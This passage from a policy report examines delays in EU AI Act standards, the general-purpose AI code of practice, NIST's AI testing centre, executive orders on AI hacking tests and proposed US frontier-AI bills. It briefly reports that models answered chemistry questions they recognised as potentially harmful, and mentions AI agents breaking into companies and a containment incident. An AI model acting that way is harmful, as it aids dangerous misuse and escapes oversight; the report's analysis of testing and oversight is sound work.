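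Late standards have already been a problem for makers of wireless devices. In 2021 the EU adopted cybersecurity duties for internet-connected radio equipment, such as phones and baby monitors, to apply from August 2024. The supporting standards, EN 18031, were late, and the EU postponed the duties by a year. Smith says that nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive assessment by a notified body until the Commission accepted the standards in 2025.

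The Commission accepted the standards only with restrictions. For example, the standards allowed some products to be used without a password, but the Commission refused to presume that such products met the law. Other restrictions covered parental controls on toys and software updates for devices that handle payments. After the Commission's decision in January 2025, manufacturers had about six months before their duties began in August.

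The Commission can accept the good parts of a flawed standard and restrict the rest, as it did with EN 18031. This is better than making every company wait for a new edition, but it leaves companies without an answer on the restricted points. For AI, those could easily be the hardest points, such as how much bias a system may have.

### The missed deadlines

The dates below come mainly from the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that it updated in October 2026.

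| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards, with a deadline of April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request and extends the deadline |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures and aim for the end of 2026 |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes postponing the high-risk duties |
| June 2026 | The European Parliament votes for the postponement |
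| October 2026 | The Commission cites the first harmonised standard |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in regulated products |

The European Parliamentary Research Service gives the extended deadline as August 2025, but the committee's own presentation, in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), gives it as August 2026. The committee missed both dates for almost all the standards.

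The original deadline was unrealistic from the start because it allowed 23 months for work that takes six years on average in Europe. The Commission cited the first standard three years and five months after the request, which is fast by comparison. The Commission made its request 14 months before the final Act was published, so the committee could start early but had to draft standards for a law that was still changing.

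### Why the drafts took so long

The size of the job and of the committee is part of the explanation. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps produce for the committee. More people means more disagreements to settle, and the group writing the risk-management standard had to work through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its draft.

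Many of these people had never written a standard before. The committee's presentation to the Council listed this among its difficulties, and Commission officials in Copenhagen largely blamed the delays on a shortage of technical expertise. CEN and CENELEC generally don't pay the experts who write their drafts, so most are either paid by an employer or volunteer their time. One EU programme, StandICT.eu, has given more than 900 European experts a total of over €7 million, or roughly €8,000 each, but that money covers digital standards of every kind. An engineer who understands machine learning well enough to write a robustness test can earn far more elsewhere.

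The committee also had less material to copy than NIST had for its Cybersecurity Framework. The Commission's research centre found in its *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* that international standards only partially covered the Act's requirements.

The best-known of them, ISO/IEC 42001, explains how an organisation should manage its use of AI. The European Commission rejected it as a basis for the Act's quality-management rules because the standard defines risk differently from the Act. ISO's management standards define risk broadly, as the effect of uncertainty, and each organisation judges that effect against its own objectives. The AI Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects a few hundred older applicants might be a small risk to the company using it but a serious one to the applicants.

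The committee had already decided in 2024 not to develop two key standards jointly with the international bodies, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported. This decision let the committee tailor the standards to the Act but gave it more work.

Fundamental rights are probably the hardest part, because the committee has to settle questions that are only partly technical. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 30% of the men who apply for a job and 20% of the women. A test can measure that gap, but someone still has to decide how large a gap is acceptable and what could justify it. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, made a similar point in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a 2025 letter to the Commission. The Ombudsman wrote that the standards bodies would have to make "broader discretionary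 choices" about how to protect safety and rights.

The Commission's quality checks make it harder to avoid these choices with vague wording. Under its checklist, requirements should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary decisions, and others should be able to reproduce the tests. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the AI drafts against the checklist and found problems with their level of detail, scope and how they fitted together. Later that year the Commission reviewed the cybersecurity draft again and asked for so many improvements that the drafters began a comprehensive rewrite.

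These reviews slowed the work, but they probably prevented longer delays. If the Commission had reviewed only the finished standards, it might have had to reject them after years of work. It has since agreed to complete its formal assessment of each draft before the public consultation, while changes are easier to make.

### The fast track

In October 2025 the boards that oversee technical work at CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The group would send each draft to the relevant working group for information and final comments, then to the public Enquiry. If the Enquiry went well, the standard could skip the Formal Vote.

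Several committee members objected. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), an account of the dispute by the law firm CMS, reports that they warned the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The disputed drafts covered datasets, bias and the trustworthiness of high-risk systems, the subjects on which the committee had found it hardest to agree.

CEN and CENELEC replied in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that the measures were exceptional and temporary. They added that the Enquiry remained open to everyone and that they had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers and small businesses.

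The reply answers only part of the objection, because people outside the small group can still comment but have less power to change the text. If a standard passes its Enquiry and skips the Formal Vote, the committee will deal with any comments in the next edition. A regulator could therefore have to accept a standard with a flaw that someone had already reported. The committee promised to start on the next edition immediately after publication, but it has not shown that it can revise a standard quickly.

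Dropping the Formal Vote is easier to defend than using a small drafting group. Nobody may make technical changes after the vote, so it adds months without improving the text. The drafting group departs further from normal practice because it decides what goes into the text.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

On 19 November 2025 the Commission also proposed amending the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would begin only after the Commission had confirmed that standards or other support were available. Companies would then have six months to comply for stand-alone systems and 12 months for AI in regulated products. Without that confirmation, the duties would begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

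Business groups wanted a delay but disagreed about its form. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) reports that SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted to keep the delay linked to the standards, and that two telecoms associations wanted it to last a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, preferred fixed dates. The consumer organisation BEUC was concerned about any delay.

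Lawmakers chose fixed dates, the latest in the proposal. Hogan Lovells' *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules* (2026) describes the provisional deal of 7 May. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote on 16 June of 423 in favour and 57 against, with 174 abstentions.

| Type of high-risk system | Original start | New start | Delay |
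|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | August 2026 | December 2027 | 16 months |
| Part of a regulated product | August 2027 | August 2028 | 12 months |

The fixed dates improve on the original proposal by removing an incentive to delay the standards. If the duties had depended on the standards, a company with experts on the committee could have postponed its own obligations by slowing the work, at least until the final dates. Companies now have a reason to want the standards early. The disadvantage is that the duties will begin even if the standards are still missing.

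The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment, which could have weighed the savings against the harm to people treated unfairly by high-risk systems in the meantime.

### Where the standards stand

The first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, covers quality management. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that it had cited the standard in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada para la gestión* (2026). The table compares the committee's December 2025 plans with the position in autumn 2026, using ETUC's newsletter, the European Parliamentary Research Service's timeline and a list from Luxembourg's standards authorities, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026).

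| Subject | Plan in December 2025 | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Enquiry to close on 22 January 2026 | Published and cited |
| Risk management | Finish the draft by mid-December | In development |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Enquiry from 23 January 2026 | In development, now in three parts |
| Accuracy and robustness | Enquiry from 11 February 2026 | In development |
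| Conformity assessment | Enquiry by February 2026 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | Settle comments on a new draft by the end of January 2026 | In development |
| Datasets | Working draft by early 2026 | In development |
| Bias | Working draft by early 2026 | In development |

"In development" can mean anything from an early draft to a text that has passed its Enquiry, so some of these may be nearly finished. But with about ten weeks left in 2026, the fast track had little chance of delivering all of them on time.

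Quality management probably came first because it is easier to standardise. EN 18286 sets requirements for how a company organises its work, such as who is responsible for what and which procedures it follows. Standards for accuracy or bias must cover how the AI system itself behaves, which is harder to measure and to agree on. A company can now get a presumption of conformity for its management procedures, but not yet for the fairness or accuracy of its product.

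The Enquiry for EN 18286 closed 270 days before the Commission announced the citation. At the same pace, another standard's Enquiry would have to close by early March 2027 for the Commission to cite that standard by 2 December 2027, when the duties for stand-alone systems begin. Companies would then have no time to use the standard before the duties begin. To give them the six months in the Commission's original proposal, the Enquiry should have closed by early September 2026.

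The Commission has two fallbacks, binding common specifications and non-binding guidelines. It preferred guidelines, and told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to write common specifications unless the finished standards proved inadequate. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, which cites documents seen by the news outlet Euractiv, reports that officials were drafting guidelines because several standards might not arrive until April 2027. Guidelines would help a company understand what the Commission expects, but they wouldn't give it a presumption of conformity.

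In October 2026, the Commission proposed a broader reform to speed up standard-setting. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the plan would let companies use interim documents to support their case that a product conforms. It would also let other standards organisations contribute. The reform could help later, but it may come too late for the first AI standards.

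Keeping the standards up to date will be another problem. International bodies published their basic standard on AI terms in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, but approved an amendment covering generative AI only in late 2025. If JTC 21 takes three years to revise its standards, they could be several generations of AI models behind.

### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues that a few large technology companies dominate JTC 21. In July 2025 it complained to the Ombudsman that the Commission had not made the process open or balanced enough. It wanted the experts' employers, any consultants' clients, and meeting minutes made public.

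The Commission replied that it had no official figures on whom the experts represented. It cited a survey that the committee's own inclusiveness group had begun in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence against the complaint. The results are on a private platform, and an "independent" expert might be a consultant with corporate clients. A head count also doesn't measure influence, since a large company can pay someone to work on standards full-time.

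Other interests do hold positions on the committee. SBS, which represents small businesses, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC, the consumer body, has experts in every working group. The EU funds some of this through grants for standards work of all kinds, which average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the trade union confederation.

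The committee's secrecy is harder to defend. Under its code of conduct, experts may not reveal who said what. Its working papers are also confidential. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told the campaigners that data protection and copyright prevented the release of the minutes, which listed the participants. In August it said its digital department did not receive the minutes directly or hold documents showing the experts' affiliations. It later told the Ombudsman that five officials from the unit supervising the AI Act could open the committee's online folders, but that these showed only which national body had appointed each expert.

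The legal dispute is about when a standard becomes law. The Commission argues that the public's right to read harmonised standards begins only when the Commission cites them, so drafts and minutes can stay private. It also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to the committee, because those rules would exclude companies that make AI systems and the committee needs their knowledge.

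The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the content of standards before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency, and made non-binding suggestions.

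The Ombudsman's decision doesn't settle whether companies have captured the standards. The case was about procedure, and the Ombudsman can investigate the Commission but not private bodies like CEN and CENELEC. Nobody has publicly identified a clause that a company inserted or weakened against the wishes of others, but the confidentiality rules would make such a clause hard to find. In the Dual EC case, investigators could trace the suspicious constants to the NSA because NIST eventually released its records. JTC 21 could allow a similar check by publishing its experts' employers and the reasons for major changes, without excluding anyone or opening every meeting to the public.

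### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for these models and was relying on a voluntary code of practice instead.

Work on the code went much faster than work in JTC 21. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. Drafting began on 30 September 2024, and the final code came out a little over nine months later, on 10 July 2025. That was ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May, but before the duties for these models began in August.

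By then more than two dozen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, had signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

Others thought it was too weak. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained during the drafting that model developers had received privileged access, including their own workshops with the experts in charge. Organisations representing authors and artists said the copyright chapter did too little to protect their work. Appointing independent experts didn't end the argument about corporate influence, but it made clear who was responsible for the text.

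The appointed experts could decide what to write after hearing comments, without waiting for national committees to agree or vote. The code was also easier to write in some ways. It applies to far fewer companies than the high-risk rules, and it lets the developers of the most capable models define and justify the level of risk they will accept. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework was quick to write for a similar reason. The code doesn't give companies a presumption of conformity, so it didn't have to meet the same legal test as the standards.

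The code left some details to be worked out later. Its eighth commitment requires developers to make particular people responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking serious risks. In October 2026, 15 months after the code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examined how to interpret that commitment. It found that the part on dividing up responsibilities most needed clarification, and offered developers a detailed checklist.

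## NIST's work on AI under its mandates since 2020

Congress gave NIST its main AI mandate more than two years before the European Commission requested standards for the AI Act. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, enacted on 1 January 2021, required NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI within two years. NIST published it on 26 January 2023, 25 days late. The agency has since written many more documents on AI, all voluntary, and set up a centre that tests AI models.

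### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST asked for comments in July 2021, published two full drafts and held three workshops. More than 240 organisations contributed. NIST also had its Cybersecurity Framework as a model, and the AI framework has a similar structure, with four functions:

1. **Govern:** the organisation decides who is responsible for AI risks and what its policies are.
2. **Map:** it describes what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm.
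3. **Measure:** it tests the system for qualities such as accuracy, security and fairness.
4. **Manage:** it decides which risks to reduce, which to accept and whether to use the system at all.

Suppose a hospital wants software that looks for tumours in chest scans. Under Map, the hospital would record that a missed tumour could delay treatment. Under Measure, it might find that the software misses 4% of tumours in men and 9% in women. Under Manage, it would decide what to do about the gap. The framework sets no limit on the gap, because NIST chose not to prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. Two hospitals could therefore get the same test results, make opposite decisions and both say they followed the framework. An organisation can also leave a risk unmeasured if it documents that it has done so.

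Choi objects to both the AI framework and the cybersecurity one mainly for this reason. NIST could hardly have set a single acceptable error rate for hospitals, banks and chatbots, but it could have said how to measure the errors. In 2023 there was little agreement on how to measure them either. Three years later, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* still described consistent practices for valid and reproducible tests as "only beginning to emerge".

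The Act required NIST to keep updating the framework but set no interval, and NIST planned a formal review by 2028. ChatGPT had appeared eight weeks before publication, so the framework was out of date on generative AI almost at once. To address this, NIST published a companion for generative AI in July 2024, which lists 12 risks and about 200 suggested actions. A year later the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended removing the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. The 2023 edition still appears to be current.

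Supporters say that many organisations have adopted the framework, but users don't have to tell NIST, so nobody has a reliable count. The framework's effect on safety is also unknown. In January 2026 NIST published a contractor's report that only sketches a possible method for finding out whether AI standards achieve their goals.

### The tasks in the 2023 order

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave NIST a series of tasks, most due within 270 days. NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* lists the tasks' main subjects.

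| Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Companion to the framework for generative AI | 26 July 2024 | Published on the day |
| Secure development of generative AI software | 26 July 2024 | Published on the day |
| Plan for international work on AI standards | 26 July 2024 | Published on the day |
| Testing environments | 26 July 2024 | Software for testing models, called Dioptra, released on the day |
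| Guidelines for testing the most capable models | 26 July 2024 | First draft on misuse published on the day, second in January 2025 |
| Report on labelling and detecting AI-generated content | June 2024 | Draft in April 2024, final in November |
| Guidelines on differential privacy, a way to protect personal data in statistics | October 2024 | Draft in December 2023, final in March 2025 |

NIST was much faster here than on most of its other work, for much the same reasons as with the Cybersecurity Framework. The guidelines on misuse were the exception. They dealt with hard questions, such as how a developer should judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and they mattered because the order required developers of the largest models to report the results of safety tests based on NIST's guidance.

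President Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, which ended that reporting duty. Repealing an order doesn't withdraw the guidelines written under it, so the finished documents remained in place, and NIST completed the privacy guidelines six weeks later. Comments on the second draft of the misuse guidelines were due by 15 March 2025, according to NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), but no final version seems to have followed.

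### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, in November 2023. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, started in February 2024 and left a year later. The Institute outlasted the Biden order, which had not created it, but the new administration changed its name and purpose.

In June 2025 NIST's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). After an executive order of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", NIST began to write "SI" instead of "AI", and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though it tests the same systems as before. *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA page updated in November 2026, also cites the order as the reason for its new vocabulary.

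The change of purpose in 2025 mattered more than the change of name. The Safety Institute had written guidelines for the responsible development of advanced AI in general. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a body that serves as industry's main contact in government and concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The body also compares American models with those of adversaries and looks for back doors in foreign systems.

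The narrower focus helps a small team, since it is easier to test whether a model can write an exploit than whether it is trustworthy. But CAISI must also represent US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help ensure American "dominance" of international standards. This gives people outside the United States a reason to doubt its comparisons of American and Chinese models, even if the tests are sound.

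### A ceiling of $10 million

Congress allowed up to $10 million for the centre in the 2024 financial year. In 2025 it mostly extended the old budget rather than passing a new detailed one. The explanatory statement for the 2026 budget, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, sets aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement as a whole, and "up to" $10 million for expanding that work through the centre.

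Ten million dollars is about half of one per cent of NIST's budget. It would cover 40 employees at $250,000 a year each in pay and overheads, with nothing left for computers. In 2023 Britain announced £100 million for the task force that became its own AI safety institute.

Members of Congress from both parties want to give the centre more resources, but they don't know how much it needs. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, whose bill would establish the centre in law, called the proposed $20 million a year "insufficient". He offered an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it because nobody could yet say what the right amount was. He also withdrew a proposal to lift a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

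### What NIST has published

Most of NIST's recent AI documents are either evaluations of particular models or advice on how to do evaluations. In 2026 the centre assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, two Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. The advice includes the draft on automated benchmarks, a paper on the statistics of test results and a review of how to monitor AI systems after release.

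Other parts of NIST also write about AI evaluation. In August 2026 the agency published a draft of the TEVV-Athlon Framework, a four-stage method for designing an evaluation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains that the framework helps organisations build their own tests instead of relying on standard ones. That suits an organisation with unusual needs, but it makes results harder to compare, and comparability is one of the main reasons for having a standard.

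The speed of this work varies widely. NIST first published its catalogue of attacks on AI systems in January 2024, replaced it in March 2025 and issued another draft in November 2026. The new draft focuses on attacks against AI agents, and NIST allowed less than six weeks for comments. NIST has revised few of its computing documents this quickly. The catalogue is easier to revise because it only defines terms and describes attacks.

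Guidance on responding to AI incidents is taking longer. The July 2025 Action Plan called for better ways to handle them. NIST held a workshop with more than 400 people in May 2026 and published the findings in November, more than 15 months after the plan. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026) lists an update to the agency's incident-response guidelines as future work.

### How to measure uplift

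On 24 November 2026 the centre published a draft guideline, SP 2400-801, on measuring "uplift". FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) defines this as the help an AI model gives people beyond what they already know. The uplift is small if a model helps a novice make a dangerous chemical that the novice could have made with the help of a search engine. Comments are open until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The final version will therefore arrive more than three years after the 2023 order first asked NIST for guidance on testing dangerous models.

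The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial. Researchers give one group a model and internet access, give another group only the internet, and compare how many people in each group complete a task. Suppose 15 out of 100 people succeed with the model and 10 out of 100 succeed without it. The measured uplift is 5 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 9 points, so the model might raise the success rate by as much as 14 points or lower it by as much as 4. A study would need nearly 700 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point effect.

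Recruiting 1,400 people for supervised laboratory work could take longer than the gap between model generations. By the time the results are ready, the model may be obsolete, and the comparison group may have access to better AI through an ordinary search engine. Researchers can use a safer task in place of making a weapon, but they then have to show that success at the safer task predicts success at making the weapon.

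A benchmark, a fixed set of questions for the model, is much cheaper than an uplift study. But it tests only the model, so it can't show whether a novice would understand the answers or could act on them. NIST has warned more generally that claims about what AI systems can do often don't match what the test measured. Agreed methods for uplift studies would help regulators and companies compare results, but the studies would still need large groups of people.

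### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump gave the most sensitive testing to other agencies. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a system for assessing how well AI models can hack. The system works as follows:

1. The agencies maintain a classified benchmark of hacking ability.
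2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can ask whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, to help operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences.

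All of this is voluntary for developers, and the order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. The three agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, who acts through NIST's director, but NIST doesn't make any of the decisions. The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, but it doesn't mention NIST's own flaw database.

There was no formal public consultation, although Politico had published a nearly identical draft 11 days earlier (Pompilio 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). On 4 August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that, according to a White House official, the agencies had finished the voluntary framework on time. Shortly before that, AI agents had broken into real companies. The agencies did in two months what might have taken NIST years,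 but outsiders cannot judge how good the result is.

There are good reasons to involve the NSA. Its staff know attack techniques they can't share with an unclassified centre, and it has far more money and people than CAISI. A public hacking test would also soon lose its value, because developers could train their models on the questions.

But the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It also objects that the government has published no criteria for becoming a trusted partner, a status that gives some companies early access to the best models. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests and that NIST publish the criteria.

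Those research centres don't depend on AI developers for money, and their staff already handle classified material. But they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be better at finding technical errors than at resisting government pressure. Giving NIST the criteria would be simpler, because the criteria need not reveal anything about the tests.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents anyway.

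Secrecy is easy to justify for the benchmark's questions and perhaps for the exact threshold, but harder to justify for the terms on which companies take part, such as what the government may do with a model during the 30 days. The NSA hacks foreign computers, so it has its own reasons to want early access to a model that is good at hacking. The order calls for limits on how the government uses these models, but the public can't find out what they are. Nobody outside the government can read and criticise the benchmark, whereas outside cryptographers could at least do that with Dual EC.

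### What NIST needs from companies

CAISSI depends on AI companies for access to their unreleased models. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI became the first to sign agreements allowing tests before and after release. The Safety Institute and its British counterpart then tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published the results that November and December. Because such agreements are voluntary, a company that disliked a report could refuse to share its next model. No public evidence shows that this has happened, but the centre's staff must know that it could. CAISSI did not need the developers' permission to test the Chinese models it assessed in 2026, because it could download them.

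Companies also supply some of the tests. In February 2025 the Safety Institute agreed to develop tests with Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. The first result, a set of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem, appeared 20 months later. Scale tried it on about 30 models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. FedScoop reports that the models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway.

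Scale has a conflict of interest because it sells services to the companies whose models it tests, and Meta, which builds its own models, bought 49% of it in June 2025. But the government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale says it kept the questions private so that no model could learn the answers in advance. Scale also had experience writing this kind of test, while NIST had a small staff and little money. Without such a partner, the government might have had no chemistry test of its own.

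In 2024, the Safety Institute hired Paul Christiano, who had led a research team at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety. Someone who has never trained a large model will find it hard to design a good test for one or to notice when a developer's explanation doesn't make sense. A rule against hiring from AI companies would exclude many of the best candidates, and government pay already makes it hard to attract them.

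NIST is trying to become less dependent. In July 2026 it launched its own AI Technology Evaluation, which will grade models on data that developers haven't seen (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). In March the centre had agreed to work with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on evaluations that protect the secrets of both developers and data owners. NIST expects the results to inform future voluntary standards. If the method works, companies will have less reason to refuse access for fear that testers might leak their technology.

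Government purchasing may give the centre more leverage than either project. The centre has an agreement to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI models before agencies use them. A developer can refuse a voluntary test with little consequence, but it may be less willing to refuse if the test affects whether the government buys its product.

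## US bills and state laws that would delegate AI safety rules

NIST's AI centre can test an unreleased American model only if the developer agrees. Several proposals in Congress would strengthen the centre or give private auditors a legal right to inspect the largest developers. California and New York have passed laws that require developers to write their own safety rules and follow them.

### The proposals in Congress

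In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which covered topics ranging from dangerous models to job training. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a much shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers only frontier models, the most capable models at a given time.

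| Proposal | Main provision | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| S. 3952 | NIST gets an AI centre to develop voluntary best practices | Introduced in the Senate on 26 February 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | The government's AI centre licenses private auditors | Draft released in June 2026, then reworked as the FRONTIER Act |
| H.R. 9363 | NIST's existing AI centre gets a basis in law | Approved by the House Science Committee on 25 June 2026 |
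| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | A new Commerce Department official sets minimum rules and licenses private auditors | Introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two House committees |

The two bills about NIST's centre would change little for developers. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would have the centre assess AI systems using public information or information that companies volunteered. NIST would have 90 days to set up the centre, but the bill's list of 17 functions includes no due date for any guideline. The House Science Committee's amended text (2026) allows 60 days. Both deadlines would be easy to meet because the centre already exists.

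Senator Maria Cantwell, who co-sponsored S. 3952, had also proposed her own framework for frontier AI by early October. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) responded that a federal framework would help consumers and companies only if it replaced the states' differing rules with one statute.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral on 23 July. One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, had hoped for a committee vote in September. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that he also wanted new language on containing AI systems, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI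 company Hugging Face. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

### Who would write the rules

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days. The duties increase with the size of the company.

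| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any amount | Publish a report with each new frontier model, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Also hire a licensed verifier |

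Under the bill, developers would write their own frameworks explaining how they identify dangerous abilities and decide whether to release a model. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. The bill doesn't mention NIST's centre. NIST's guidelines would matter mainly because developers would have to explain how they incorporate "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches", though developers could choose which of those approaches to use.

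The Under Secretary could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability each year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026 would have an equally capable successor in 2028 that takes 5 × 10^25, which the bill wouldn't cover. The bill directs the Under Secretary to take such gains in efficiency into account, but the Under Secretary could respond only by raising the threshold, which would exempt even more models.

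The case for the restriction is that computing is getting cheaper, so ordinary models will eventually pass 10^26 operations, and an official who could lower the threshold could impose duties on small companies without a vote in Congress. But the revenue and spending tests already protect small companies from the most expensive duties. Letting the official move the threshold in either direction would be safer.

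### Who would check the developers

The annual auditor would check whether a large developer had followed its own framework. For very large developers, an independent verification organisation (IVO) would also judge whether the framework was good enough. The system would work as follows:

1. An organisation applies for a licence with a plan that sets out its own tests and methods.
2. The Under Secretary grants the licence if the organisation is independent of the AI industry and its plan is adequate.
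3. A very large developer hires the IVO and gives it access to staff, systems and unredacted records.
4. The IVO reports to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months.
5. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the IVO has another seven to judge whether that is enough.
6. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

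The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It covers risks from models a company uses only internally as well as models it releases.

An IVO would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. One simple way is to multiply the cost of a disaster by its probability. Suppose one IVO estimates that a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the model passes. If another IVO puts the chance at 1 in 20, the expected harm is $50 billion and the model fails. Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities well enough to say which IVO is right.

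Deciding how much risk the public should accept is a political decision as well as a technical one, because the people who benefit from a model may not be the ones it endangers. The Under Secretary could narrow the IVOs' discretion by setting minimum requirements for their assessments. Without detailed requirements, private firms would make that decision, and each could use a different test.

### What happens if a rule is late

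The FRONTIER Act has firm deadlines for officials, but the consequences of missing them vary.

| Late step | Deadline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
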